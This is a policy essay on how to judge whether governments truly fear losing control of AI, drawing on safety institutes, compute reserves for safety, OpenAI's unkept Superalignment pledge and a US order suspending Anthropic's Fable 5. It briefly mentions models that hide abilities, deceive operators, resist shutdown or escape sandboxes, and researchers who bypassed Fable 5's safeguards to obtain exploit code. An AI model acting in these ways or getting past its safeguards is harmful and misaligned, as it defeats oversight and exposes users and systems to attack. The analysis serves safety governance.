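An order to control dangerous AI achieves little unless somebody has the power to carry it out. A government takes a risk when it gives this power to a worried expert, because she may block a project that ministers want, spend money they had planned to spend elsewhere, or resign and tell the newspapers why. An adviser can also resign in public, but as long as she stays, ministers can acknowledge her warnings without acting on them.

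Suppose a government lets an expert stop any AI training run she thinks dangerous. She has a 50% chance of stopping one during her term, and the delay would do 20 units of economic harm. A frightened government thinks that stopping a run that alarmed its own expert would avert 30 units of harm, so it expects to gain 5 by appointing her. A government that is only pretending to be frightened thinks stopping the run would avert no harm, so it expects to lose 10. If being believed abroad is worth only 6 units to the pretending government, it will give her an advisory title instead.

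But the pretender could grant her the veto and dismiss her the first time she used it. If the embarrassment and lost trust from dismissing her amounted to a loss of 4, the expected loss from appointing her would fall to 2, leaving the pretender with a net gain of 4. An observer therefore needs to know how hard she would be to remove, as well as what she is allowed to do.

### A checklist for authority

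| Power | What real authority looks like | What a hollow version looks like |
|---|---|---|
| Veto or sign-off | Developers cannot train or release a model until the body agrees | The body offers comments that developers may ignore |
| Budget | The body has its own money for several years | It borrows staff from other institutions |
| Access to unreleased models | Testers see a model while its developer can still change it | Testers get the version that the public can buy |
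| Direct line to leaders | The head can take a warning to the president or premier unasked | The head waits for an invitation |
| Security of tenure | Ministers can remove the head only for stated reasons | Ministers can replace the head overnight |
| Promotion and punishment | Officials who let a safety failure happen lose promotion | Superiors reward growth whatever happens to safety |

An expert needs access to the models to use a veto well, because otherwise she has to rely on what companies tell her. Access without a veto would only let her observe.

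Promotion and punishment affect the most people, because they also influence officials who have never met the expert. Chinese local officials have long worked under "one-vote veto" targets, under which a failure in one area, such as social stability, can cancel good marks in all the others. If Beijing set such a target for loss of control, every official whose district has a large AI developer would have a personal reason to care about it.

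Giving a body all six powers may not show whether the government fears loss of control, since a censor or a cyber-defence agency needs much the same ones. The observer also has to look at what the staff know how to test.

An expert's decision to take or leave a government post is a further clue. Someone who leaves a well-paid job at an AI company for such a post has probably asked what it allows her to do, and may have had better answers than any foreigner could get. If she leaves within months, she may have found that the answers were wrong, although she may also have left simply for higher pay.

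### China's association

China's counterpart to a national AI safety institute is the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA), which launched in February 2025 alongside the AI summit in Paris. *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025) examines CnAISDA for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, an American think tank, using dozens of interviews and hundreds of Chinese-language sources.

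The people behind the association are plainly worried. Andrew Yao, the only Chinese winner of the Turing Award, computer science's highest prize, told a Shanghai conference in 2024 that if people did nothing, "we are going to be eliminated". Xue Lan, an outside adviser to the State Council, co-wrote an article in *Science* that warned of an irreversible loss of human control. Zeng Yi, of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, signed a 2023 statement that compared the risk of extinction from AI to pandemics and nuclear war. Fu Ying, a former vice minister of foreign affairs, does not appear on the website but seems closely connected to the association.

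The association has little authority. It is a network of existing universities, laboratories and research bodies. Its listed phone number and address are at Tsinghua University, and in mid-2025 it had no formal secretariat. Some of its members test AI models, but the association itself did not appear to be set up to do so. One member, which belongs to the industry ministry, has little experience with AI. Singer and colleagues suggest it may be there to balance the safety experts with an advocate for development.

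Its leaders do well on only one item in the checklist, access to people in power. Xue advises the cabinet, and Xi has written Yao a public letter of praise. The Carnegie researchers saw a 2025 speech by Xi as a sign that the group might be influencing the leadership, but they concluded that the government's backing "likely stems primarily from aspirations for global participation".

The association's history supports them. Chinese experts had wanted an institute since Britain and the United States announced theirs in November 2023, and several groups in Beijing and Shanghai competed for the role. The government only had to let some worried people who had already organised themselves represent the country, rather than recruit them. DigiChina's *What do we know about China's new AI safety institute?* (2025) adds that the government had a reason to do so, because other countries had left China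 out of their network of institutes and the association could claim a seat.

The Chinese association's focus on catastrophic risk is some evidence that Beijing wanted more than a seat. France and India announced their own institutes in January 2025 without mentioning that advanced AI might be hard to control, and Beijing could have copied them. However, the British and American institutes had begun with a concern about catastrophic risk, so a newcomer who wanted to be taken seriously had reason to share it.

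As a rough guess, a frightened Chinese government would have backed the association with probability 0.9, and one that mainly wanted global influence would have backed it with probability 0.7. On those numbers, the government's backing would raise the probability that its fear is sincere from 30% to about 36%.

By 2026 the association had become more technical but, as far as outsiders can tell, it had not gained power. In July it held a closed-door meeting in Shanghai for more than 70 people, including science officials from foreign embassies. Yao named "long-horizon loss of control" as one of three main risks and presented his team's work on automated testing, and a researcher from the Shanghai AI Laboratory described a way to grade the maturity of an AI developer's safety work. The Institute for AI International Governance's *Closed-Door Evening Dialogue on "Frontier AI Safety and Critical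 Infrastructure"* (2026), an account by one of the hosts, still calls the association a platform for dialogue between China and foreign institutes. It mentions no power to inspect a Chinese developer or delay a model. In late 2025, AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* had also pointed to obstacles to turning the association's ambition into influence.

Beijing has at least let these experts keep talking. In April 2026 Zeng and Xue joined the American senator Bernie Sanders on a public panel where, according to MIRI, Zeng said that nobody had a practical way to keep superintelligence safe. Xue was a main speaker at the association's meeting three months later. A government that thought such warnings were false and dangerous could have silenced both men. But Beijing gives up little by tolerating them as long as they have no power to stop anything, and their reputation abroad is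 useful to China.

### The American centre

The US Commerce Department created the AI Safety Institute in November 2023 at President Biden's direction. In June 2025 the Trump administration renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), and Commerce Secretary Lutnick said that its standards would no longer limit innovators. The National Institute of Standards and Technology, which houses the centre, described it as industry's "primary point of contact" (NIST, 2025).

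In a March 2026 presentation, NIST (2026) listed five focus areas for the centre:

- spreading AI through the American economy
- encouraging other countries to adopt American AI
- tracking competition with China
- helping companies deploy American AI securely
- protecting American AI from adversaries

Work on secure deployment could include tests for loss of control, but nothing in the list requires them.

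The centre's leadership changed three times in the next four months. In April the Commerce Department chose Collin Burns, a former OpenAI and Anthropic researcher whose published work on how people might supervise AI systems more capable than themselves bore directly on loss of control. The department replaced him with Chris Fall while Burns was still completing the paperwork (Mitchell, 2026, *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher*). Fall had run the Energy Department's Office of Science in Trump's first term and then, according to MeriTalk's *Trump Administration Taps Chris Fall to Lead CAISI*, spent nearly four years at MITRE, a non-profit research organisation.

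The department said only that it had decided to go in a different direction. Sources told the Washington Post that officials had pushed Burns out because he had worked for Anthropic, according to the Ukrainian news site InternetUA. The administration was then fighting Anthropic because the company had refused to give the Pentagon unrestricted use of its AI.

If that account is right, the dismissal had nothing to do with anyone's opinion of runaway AI, but it still shows something about the administration's priorities. The National Security Agency was reportedly using Anthropic's newest model that same month, so the administration was willing to use the company's technology but not to employ its former researcher. Officials badly frightened of losing control of AI would probably have overlooked where Burns had worked.

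Fall resigned in July, after three months. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that NIST's director, Arvind Raman, would serve as acting head and that the department expected to name a successor within weeks. An official said Fall's appointment had always been temporary. That may be true, but the department did not mention this in April when it announced Fall as "the next Director".

Nearly 16 weeks later, ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) reported that the centre still had no permanent head, had lost staff and had stopped publishing its findings on how safely AI systems performed. The centre, now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, receives $10 million a year. If each employee cost $250,000 in pay and overheads, that would cover 40 people and leave nothing for computers.

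An empty post is fairly good evidence of low priority, because even a government only pretending to fear AI catastrophe would want to fill it with someone impressive. The post may also be empty because vetting is slow or candidates can earn far more at an AI company. But Trump named the head of a new AI task force within days of a White House lunch with AI executives in late September, so his administration can fill a post quickly when he cares about it.

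The centre can test models, but only because companies agree to it. In May 2026 it signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, according to Knowledge Hub Media's *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With Google DeepMind, Microsoft, and xAI*. NIST records that in April the centre evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro, a Chinese model that anyone can download. The centre has no power comparable to the export controls that the Commerce Department used against Anthropic in June.

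In October, Senators Maria Cantwell and Mike Rounds asked the administration to make safety standards and independent testing mandatory. Johnson (2026), in *Senators press Trump admin to rally federal government around AI safety, security*, reports that their letter also called for more rigorous tests of whether models can escape a sandbox, the closed environment in which developers test them. The request for sandbox tests is specific to loss of control, but it is evidence about the senators, not the administration.

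### Has the authority moved to the White House?

A Chinese analyst who watched only the centre might miss where American decisions are now made. On 4 October Trump put Jay Clayton, his director of national intelligence, in charge of a "Super Intelligence Force" that reports to the President and his chief of staff, Susie Wiles. Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026) lists other members, including the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, the Pentagon's chief technology officer and the head of the government's personnel office.

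The task force has the direct access to the leader that the centre lacked, and Clayton can see secret intelligence. But Trump said its purpose was to keep America in the lead and protect the interests of Americans. Clayton used to chair the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates financial markets (Combs, 2026, *Donald Trump says Jay Clayton will lead AI 'super intelligence' task force*). None of the jobs held by the named members has much to do with keeping an AI system under control. A government worried about Chinese spies, consumer fraud or military AI might have chosen the same people.

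Two former officials told the Associated Press, in a story carried by ABC News, that the White House had also recently asked the centre's officials to report to it informally. Critics fear that the White House will soften the centre's findings to please the industry, while others hope that the centre will gain prominence and money. A president might make this change because he feared AI catastrophe or because he wanted to avoid embarrassing reports. The change probably does not explain why publication stopped, because Congress was already asking about that in August.

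The next budget should help show whether the president wants earlier warning of dangerous models or silence. Only the first would require raising the centre's funding above $10 million to pay for more testers.

### Britain's institute

Britain and the United States both announced their institutes at the Bletchley Park summit in November 2023, and Britain renamed its own the AI Security Institute in February 2025. By the Associated Press's figures, the British institute's budget is roughly $80 million a year, about eight times that of the American centre. It tests models for dangerous biological and cyber capabilities. Its researchers also work on "safety cases", in which a developer has to explain step by step why its system is unlikely to cause a catastrophe. Singer and colleagues describe the institute's testing and research but do not mention any power to stop a release.

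The American centre looks neglected by comparison. A lack of money does not explain this, since the United States is much richer, and it is also home to most of the companies whose models need testing.

But Britain's spending is weaker evidence of fear than its size suggests. Most of the developers that the institute examines are foreign-owned, so a harsh finding harms British industry less than the same finding by the American government would harm American industry. Britain's expertise also gives it influence over Californian laboratories, which it has few other ways to affect. A British government with only mild worries might therefore think the institute worth the money. Giving the institute power to delay a model that British ministers badly wanted would be stronger evidence of fear.

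### Who has the leader's ear?

Job titles are a poor guide to influence. A leader may ignore the safety adviser and listen to an old friend, and a loyal official may get an AI post as a reward without having any views on AI. Fuhrmann found that, with nuclear programmes, governments seem to respond to a foreign leader's background. They may make the same mistake with appointees. Yao's speeches show what Yao thinks, which may not be what Xi thinks.

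An outsider can gauge an adviser's influence by checking whether officials later adopt his proposals. In 2021 a government advisory committee that Xue chaired published ethical norms, which included a call to ensure that AI is always under human control. Xi used almost the same words in his July 2026 speech. But the phrase is so general that his speechwriters could easily have found it elsewhere, and it had no practical consequences in either text. A distinctive proposal would be better evidence, particularly one that the industry ministry had opposed. If Xue's circle proposed that inspectors must approve certain training runs, and the State Council ordered this a year later, an outsider could be fairly confident that the circle had influenced the decision.

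### What would a dismissal after a warning show?

Suppose the head of a safety institute warns that a new model resists shutdown, and the government dismisses her a week later. A government that doesn't care about the danger might do this, but so might a frightened one, if she had caused a panic or told a rival about a weakness.

Suppose, for illustration, that a sincerely frightened government would dismiss her with probability 0.2 and an unafraid one with probability 0.5. Her dismissal then lowers a 30% belief in sincere fear to 15%. Suppose also that, after dismissing her, a frightened government would quietly stop the model with probability 0.6 and an unafraid one with probability 0.05. If the government does stop the model, the belief rises to 67%. The government's treatment of the model is therefore stronger evidence of its fear than its treatment of the person who warned about it.

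The start of the Covid-19 pandemic is a real example. On 3 January 2020 police in Wuhan reprimanded Li Wenliang, a doctor who had warned colleagues about a new illness. Less than three weeks later the authorities sealed off the city of 11 million people. A foreign observer who had judged only by the reprimand would have thought that China did not take the disease seriously. The police were punishing a breach of information control, and different officials later decided how to respond to the virus. (In March, after Li had died of the disease, the police withdrew the reprimand and apologised.)

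Whether the warning was public also matters. Dismissing someone for talking to journalists may show only that the government values secrecy. If an official raised the alarm only through the proper channels, her removal is harder to reconcile with real fear, unless she was bad at the job. But outsiders are least likely to hear about that kind of dismissal.

Punishing an official who had suppressed a warning would be much stronger evidence of fear. It would teach other officials to pass bad news upwards, and a government that was only pretending to be afraid would not want more of it.

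## What does computing power reserved for safety reveal?

An official with the authority to stop a dangerous model still has to find out which models are dangerous, and that takes computing power. Testers run a model many times to see whether it hides its abilities or resists shutdown, and researchers trying to make it safer have to retrain it repeatedly. While chips are being used for this work, they can't be used to train a stronger model.

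Safety compute (computing power reserved for making AI systems safer or testing them) is a promising index because governments and companies want advanced chips for the AI race. The UK government's *UK Compute Roadmap* (2025) put the largest cloud companies' spending on computing infrastructure at over $300 billion in 2025. An observer can also count chips and the hours they run, unlike an adviser's influence.

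### What would a tenth of a million chips be worth?

Suppose a country has one million advanced chips and reserves 10% of them for safety for a year. At an illustrative price of $2 per chip-hour, the reserve costs

100,000 chips × 8,760 hours × $2 ≈ $1.75 billion.

That is 175 times the annual budget of the American government's testing centre. But if the country had planned to use all million chips for a six-month training run, the run would take 6 ÷ 0.9, or about 6.7, months on the remaining 900,000, which is about 20 days longer. An observer should measure the strategic sacrifice as well as the money, because the sacrifice looks small here even though the sum looks large.

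If a government reserves a share *f* of its chips for safety, a training run on the remaining chips takes longer by a fraction *f*/(1 − *f*). As *f* rises, this delay grows faster than the cost of the reserved chips.

| Share reserved | Cost for a year | Delay to a six-month run |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | $1.75 billion | 20 days |
| 20% | $3.5 billion | 46 days |
| 33% | $5.8 billion | 90 days |
| 50% | $8.8 billion | 6 months |

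A government that is only pretending to fear AI catastrophe would weigh the delay from reserving computing power against the benefit of being believed. If a convincing reserve would persuade its rival to halt for 90 days, the pretender can reserve 10%, lose 20 days and come out 70 days ahead. Ignoring money, it gains on these numbers from reserving any share below about a third. The reserve begins to meet the separating condition only above that share, where the delay is too long for a pretender but may still be acceptable to a frightened government, which also values the safety work.

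Even the 20 days may overstate the sacrifice. Many of a country's chips serve customers instead of training models, and if the government took its tenth from those, companies would lose revenue but the training run would finish on time. If it instead reserved its oldest chips, and these were a third as powerful as the rest, the run would lose only about a week. Chips scattered among distant data centres are hard to combine in one large run, so reserving them would also delay training little. An observer therefore needs to know which chips the government reserved and what they would otherwise have been doing.

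On the other hand, 20 days is a lot if the two countries' best models are only three weeks apart.

### Why does the same share mean more from a government short of chips?

Reserving chips for safety costs a government only money if it can buy replacements. If American companies could rent another 100,000 chips the week after Washington reserved 100,000, their training run would not slow down. But when no more chips are available at any price, reserving them also delays training, and their market price badly understates what the government has given up. China is closer to this position because American restrictions limit its supply of advanced chips.

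Suppose a second country has only 100,000 chips and wants to train the same model as the first. Using all of them, it would need five years. Reserving a tenth would add almost seven months, and the 10,000 reserved chips would be worth only $175 million a year at $2 per chip-hour. The second country's sacrifice is a tenth of the first's in money but ten times as large in delay. In practice, it would train a smaller model or look for a more efficient method, but it would still give up something it badly wanted.

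The comparison can be unfair to a poor but frightened government. If a useful safety laboratory needs 20,000 chips, it would take 2% of the first country's supply and 20% of the second's. The second government might reserve nothing and hope to learn from research published abroad. A country short of the best chips may also have plenty of worse ones that its companies don't want, and reserving those would be little sacrifice.

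### What have governments set aside?

In its 2025 roadmap, the British government guaranteed the AI Security Institute dedicated access to public computing power for evaluating models, attacking them to find weaknesses, and analysing the risks of the most advanced systems. The institute decides how to divide its allocation, but the guarantee doesn't specify a number of chips or hours.

The machines themselves are easier to measure. Britain's most powerful public AI computer, Isambard-AI, has 5,448 advanced Nvidia chips, according to the University of Bristol's *Lifting the lid on Isambard-AI, the UK’s fastest AI supercomputer*. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries that tracks AI policy, lists 1,024 Intel processors in the other main cluster, Dawn, at Cambridge. Running nonstop, Isambard-AI would supply about 48 million chip-hours a year, worth $95 million at $2 each. The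 whole machine has about a twentieth as many chips as the reserve in the example.

The government plans to expand this public resource from 21 to 420 AI exaFLOPS by 2030 (one exaFLOPS is a quintillion calculations per second). The institute's allocation would also grow twentyfold if it is entitled to a percentage, but if it is entitled to a fixed number of chips, its share would shrink to a twentieth of what it was.

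Readers can compare any figure the institute publishes with other users' allocations. Start-ups backed by the government's Sovereign AI fund can receive up to 1 million hours each on Isambard-AI, equivalent to using 114 chips for a year, according to the University of Bristol's *Isambard-AI supercomputer powers £500m UK Sovereign AI fund*. The public research funder UK Research and Innovation offered between 50,000 and 1.4 million hours per project in its *AIRR compute opportunity*, and its listed priorities were scientific ones such as nuclear fusion and medical research. If the institute received less time than a single start-up, the guarantee would seem to mean little.

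How much Britain gives up by guaranteeing the institute computing power depends on who else wants the chips. Salmon (2026), in *The AI Research Resource and the UK's compute needs*, reports that an official evaluation found enough capacity for everyone in the first phase, but that demand is now starting to reach the limit, partly because of the start-ups. An allocation to the institute would have displaced hardly anyone at first, so it is better evidence of the government's fear now that capacity is becoming scarce.

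Salmon's other figures show that the total can be hard to establish, even in a country that publishes a lot. A second study for the government put British demand at 33 to 40 billion chip-hours a year and estimated that national facilities meet about 15% of it. But 15% of 33 billion is about 5 billion hours, roughly a hundred times what Isambard-AI could supply in a year. The study relied on a survey that probably over-represented users of the national facilities, so the 15% may be much too high.

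Britain has no contender for the world's best AI model, so the institute's computing hours would otherwise go to scientists and start-ups. Reserving the same share for safety would be stronger evidence of fear in the United States or China, which have contenders.

In October 2026 the government promised the institute another £120 million ($161 million), according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*. If the institute spent all of it on chips at $2 an hour each, it could run about 9,200 of them for a year, but the money is for testing, research and technical standards, and much of it will presumably go on salaries. EconoTimes' *UK Directs £415 Million in Listed AI Funding to Security Programs* (2026) reports that the same plan gave £130 million to two cybersecurity programmes and £165 million to biosecurity. Most of the security money therefore addresses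 what people might do with AI rather than the risk of AI acting by itself.

Companies have also promised Britain computing power. *Nvidia donerer regnekraft til KI-forskning i Storbritannia* (Meese, 2026) reports that Nvidia, which makes most of the chips in question, pledged $250 million worth over five years for research on the safety of AI agents. At $2 per chip-hour, $50 million a year would keep about 2,850 chips running, more than half as many as Isambard-AI has. *Nvidia pledges $250 million in compute resources to boost UK AI safety* (The News International, 2026) adds that the pledge will support academic laboratories. OpenAI is contributing £100 million in computing power and model credits to the planned biosecurity laboratory.

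These gifts may help research a lot, but they reveal little about the British government's beliefs, because it gives up none of its own chips to receive them. Testers also need models, and Meese reports that President Trump had barred American companies from testing theirs at the British institute, and relented only in the week of Nvidia's pledge.

The United States also has a shared public computing resource. The NAIRR Task Force (2023), which Congress created to plan a National AI Research Resource, listed AI safety among the areas that wider access to computing could help, along with auditing, testing and reducing bias. CSET tallied the computing power of the pilot that followed, machine by machine. It found that only part of one large system, Delta, was available to the pilot, but it could not tell how large a part. The tally also doesn't measure how much of the computing time goes to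 safety.

If the American testing centre spent its entire $10 million annual budget on renting chips, and nothing on staff, it could keep about 570 running. It may be able to borrow computing time from national laboratories or test models on the developers' own machines, so a small budget does not prove that it does little testing. But the budget is too small for a Chinese analyst to see it as an American sacrifice.

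It is unclear how much computing power, if any, China's government reserves for safety. The best place to look would be the Shanghai AI Laboratory, which both develops its own models and studies catastrophic risk. An observer would want to know how many chip-hours its safety researchers and its other teams each get.

Beijing has a reason to keep such figures secret even if they would reflect well on it. To prove that it had reserved a tenth of its chips, it would have to reveal how many it had, which would help American officials find gaps in their restrictions. So the lack of a Chinese figure is only weak evidence that China is unafraid.

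### What happened to OpenAI's 20%?

In July 2023 OpenAI announced the Superalignment team to work out how to control AI systems more capable than people. It promised the effort "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years". The company disbanded the team less than a year later. Six people familiar with the team's work told Kahn (2024), in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, that the team had never received anything close to that share.

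The promise was vague as well as unfulfilled. One of Kahn's sources said nobody had told the team whether it meant 20% in each of the four years, 5% a year, or 1% or 2% at first with most of the computing power coming at the end.

OpenAI had also tied the promise to the computing power it had secured by July 2023. If a company's supply tripled every year, chips equal to 20% of the original supply would make up less than 7% of the total after one year and about a quarter of 1% after four. The company could keep its promise even as safety became a negligible part of its work.

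The best evidence in Kahn's account is how OpenAI treated the team's requests for more computing power. The company set computing budgets every quarter, and researchers could ask for extra time between budgets. Kahn's sources said senior managers routinely turned the team down. These refusals were ordinary business decisions, made without an outside audience in mind, so they come much closer to an index than the public pledge does. Someone judging a government could likewise check whether its safety institute gets more chips when it asks for them, especially when a favoured company wants the same ones.

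The pledge may have been sincere at first, despite the refusals. Ilya Sutskever, who led the team with Jan Leike, lost his influence after he voted to dismiss the chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023. Five of the sources said that access to chips got worse after that, though another said it had been a problem from the beginning. Some of the company's leaders may have meant the promise while others never intended to keep it, and a government could be divided in the same way.

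Later disclosures have not settled how much computing power OpenAI provided. In a 2024 letter, the company said it had promised the computing power to AI safety and denied ever committing it to the Superalignment team. That makes the promise much easier to keep, because many teams can describe their work as safety. daily.dev's *Sam Altman promised billions for AI safety. Here’s what OpenAI actually spent*, a summary of a New Yorker investigation, puts the team's share at 1–2%. The figure is second-hand, but it fits what Kahn's sources said.

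In August 2026, OpenAI said that its new safety monitoring added about 20% to its use of computing power (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI's safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead*). This does not fulfil its 2023 pledge of 20%, which was for research on controlling future systems, whereas monitoring watches the systems that the company already runs. The percentages also have different bases. If monitoring adds a fifth to the computing that a task needs, it accounts for a sixth of the total.

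A promised share of computing power is a signal until outsiders can measure it. A government that announced a 10% reserve tomorrow could, like OpenAI in July 2023, take the chips back a week later. Observers should therefore pay more attention to the computing hours that safety researchers used last year than to the share they have been promised over the next four years.

### Which work counts as safety?

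Much safety work also makes AI more capable or easier to sell. Researchers interested in safety did much of the early work on training models with human ratings of their answers, and the technique later helped make ChatGPT a successful product. In December 2023 the Superalignment team published experiments in which a weaker model supervised a stronger one. This technique might help people keep control of a superhuman system, but a company could also use it to train a product for tasks that its staff can't check.

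A government can therefore reserve chips for "safety" and still use them for the race. Suppose it has one million chips and reports reserving 100,000 for safety. It uses 60,000 of these to train models to follow instructions better, 30,000 to watch for hackers, and 10,000 to test whether models deceive their operators or try to escape. A government that cared only about good products and cybersecurity would want the first 90,000 anyway. The other 10,000 are 1% of the country's chips, and doing without them would delay the six-month run by less than two days.

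Counting only those 10,000 would be too strict, because a model that follows instructions better may be easier to control, and a frightened government would pay for that research too. The share of computing power that counts as evidence of fear is between 1% and 10%, depending on how much of the other work the government would have funded without any fear of losing control.

Observers can narrow the range by looking at what happens to the results. If the researchers find a method that makes models both safer and more capable, a government worried mainly about control might let companies use it only after testing. A government that passes every result straight to its leading company is harder to distinguish from one that is subsidising that company. But a frightened government should also share methods that prevent accidents, so interpreting this evidence requires details of the particular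 method.

### How could an outsider check?

An outsider has to establish both that the chips are unavailable for the AI race and that they are used for safety work. Existing methods are better at establishing that the chips are unavailable.

| Method | What it can establish | Main weakness | Maturity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip counts | How many chips are at a declared site | Chips may be hidden elsewhere | Simple where inspectors have access |
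| Power, heat and network readings | Whether chips are running, with clues to the type of work | A government can disguise the work | Measurement is routine, but identifying disguised work is unproven |
| Workload records | Which team used the chips, and for what | The operator can omit or relabel jobs | Companies keep such records, but outsiders have to trust them |
| Inspection on site | Whether chips are off, and what staff are doing with them | The host controls access and may fear for its secrets | Long established for nuclear sites, and new for AI |

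Power use is the easiest to observe from a distance. If each chip and its cooling together need 1.4 kilowatts, then 100,000 chips need 140 megawatts, which is hard to hide from anyone who can monitor the electricity supply. But high power use doesn't show what a data centre's chips are being used for.

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty, would combine inspections with monitoring of power, heat and network traffic. If these could not give enough assurance that a group of chips was complying, the operator would have to switch the chips off, and inspectors would keep checking that they stayed off. The draft cites the International Atomic Energy Agency, which already supplements its inspections of nuclear sites with round-the-clock surveillance.

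A government that switched chips off would prove convincingly that it had given up computing power, but the chips would then do no safety research. A frightened government would gain less this way than by using them for that research, unless it wanted a slower AI race.

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) describes a way to identify what running chips are doing by training a classifier, a program that sorts computing jobs into types. Inspectors would first get temporary access to the code at some data centres to match each type of job to its pattern of power use, network traffic and memory use. They would then use the classifier at other sites without reading the code there.

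The method may not work against a government that is trying to cheat. Its chips and models may differ from those the inspectors learned from. The government can also slow its training so that the readings look like those of a model answering users' questions. In the paper's example, this makes training take twice as long or need twice as many chips, which a determined government might accept. The paper concludes that it is unclear whether such classifiers would work between countries.

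Computing power reserved for safety is even harder to verify, because safety research often involves training. Retraining a model to accept shutdown can produce the same power readings as retraining it to write better software. Distinguishing the two requires records of the work or people who understand it.

Companies have begun to admit outside assessors. In November 2026 OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four organisations, Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, that would assess its models' alignment, its safeguards and its monitoring. The arrangements include a secure place to work on site and discussions with employees. OpenAI agreed to admit these assessors, and they are not auditing how it divides its chips. A rival government's inspectors would ask for more and be much less welcome, but the arrangement is at least a start on working out how outsiders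 can examine a laboratory without exposing everything in it.

A reserve large enough to be convincing needs the most checking, because it is also the kind a government has most reason to cheat on. Suppose the government with a million chips secretly uses its 10% reserve for the training run, at half speed to disguise the work. The delay falls from 20 days to about 10, a small reward for the risk of being caught. If the government had promised to reserve half its chips, the same trick would cut the delay from six months to two.

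## What does it reveal when a government slows its leading AI companies?

Unlike reserving chips for safety, which a government can reverse, slowing its companies costs them time they can't recover. If it makes a national champion (a company whose success it treats as a national interest) hold back a new model, the company loses sales and prestige, and the country may lose part of its lead over a rival. Foreign observers can also see the delay without the government's help, because customers notice when a product disappears. Delay may therefore be the strongest of the four candidate indices.

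A slowdown's main weakness as a signal is that governments also delay AI products for reasons other than fear of catastrophe. They may fear hackers, dislike what a chatbot tells people, or be quarrelling with the company that made the product. The United States and China have both restricted AI products, but it isn't obvious that officials in either country were thinking about loss of control.

### How much does a delay sacrifice?

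Officials who halt a product without naming an end date accept the risk of a long delay, even if they relent after a week. An observer should therefore judge the sacrifice by how long officials expected the halt to last, which may be very different from how long it lasted. A government that was only pretending to fear catastrophe would prefer a short pause with a fixed end.

The sacrifice also depends on the size of the lead and on what the company may still do while it waits. Suppose a country is *L* days ahead of its rival, its government delays the leading company's model by *d* days, and a share *k* of the company's development work stops during the delay. The remaining lead is then

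*L* − *kd*.

Two delays of the same length can differ greatly as evidence of a government's fear, because one may shorten the country's lead much more than the other. For example, a country might be 60 days ahead when its government imposes a 30-day delay. If the government only forbids the company to sell the model, most researchers carry on with the next one. With *k*, the fraction of the delay that is lost from the lead, at 0.1, the lead falls to 57 days. If the government stops the training itself, *k* is 1 and the lead falls to 30 days. A country that was only 20 days ahead would then end up 10 days behind.

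It also matters which company is delayed, because a government that doesn't fear AI may still delay one it dislikes. Suppose a delay would do 10 units of harm to the country, and convincing other countries that it fears AI is worth 5 to the government. An unafraid government sees no safety benefit in a delay, so it won't delay a company it favours. But if it values hurting a company it dislikes at 6, delaying that company leaves it 1 unit ahead.

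Finally, an observer has to ask whether the government chose the delay and why. The reason officials give in public is a signal like any other statement. The conditions the company has to meet before officials let it continue are better evidence, because they have practical consequences.

### The withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public on 9 June 2026. It gave Mythos 5, the same underlying model with fewer safeguards, only to selected partners for defending computer systems. Three days later the Commerce Department ordered the company to keep both models from all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone. Access returned on 1 July.

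The Chinese company Moonshot launched its Kimi K3 model 37 days after Fable 5 came out, according to scaling01's *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* The withdrawal kept Fable 5 off the market for 19 of those days, slightly more than half. Kimi K3's test scores seemed to match those of the best American models, although scaling01 thought they needed a closer look. RANE, a risk-intelligence company, warned in *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026) that such restrictions could slow American innovation and hand Chinese rivals a victory.

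But the order affected sales more than research. Anthropic's American staff could keep building the next model, and on 26 June the department let the company's foreign employees use Mythos 5 again. A Chinese analyst should count the lost customers as a real sacrifice but shouldn't assume that the United States lost 19 days of technical progress.

Officials may not have planned even that sacrifice. They barred foreigners, but Anthropic couldn't tell foreigners from Americans, so the ban became a general shutdown. If officials expected the company to keep serving Americans, they chose something much milder than what happened. Still, they knew the result within hours and granted the first exemptions only after two weeks, so they were at least willing to tolerate it.

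The department has not published its letter. Anthropic complained in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* that the letter gave no specific details of the national security concern. The law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies two legal grounds. One was the power to place interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security, and the other concerned products that might reach military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia.

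These grounds fit a fear of foreign spies and hackers, but they are weaker evidence of that fear than they seem. The department had never before treated an AI model itself as a controlled technology, or online access to one as an export. Officials were stretching the law to cover AI models, and would have had to stretch it in much the same way if they had feared loss of control.

The scope of the order is more revealing, because a model that nobody can stop is just as dangerous when an American is using it. The sequence in which the models came back is revealing too. On 26 June the department approved Mythos 5, the version with fewer safeguards, for a group of American organisations that run or defend critical infrastructure. The general public got Fable 5 five days later. Giving trusted users access first makes sense if officials were worried about who was using the model. If they were worried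 about what the model itself might do, they had less reason to start with the version that had fewer safeguards, or to put it in power companies and banks.

### Was it a cyber scare or a quarrel?

The order followed a report by Amazon researchers who had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards. They got the model to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one.

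Anthropic tested the finding and replied that every model it tried, including much weaker ones, could produce the same demonstration. The company had an obvious interest in making the problem look small. But if it was right, the report alone hardly justified recalling a product that Anthropic said hundreds of millions of people used. Officials may have worried less about these particular flaws than about what a better bypass might expose. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 share an underlying model, so only the safeguards kept Mythos's hacking abilities from the public.

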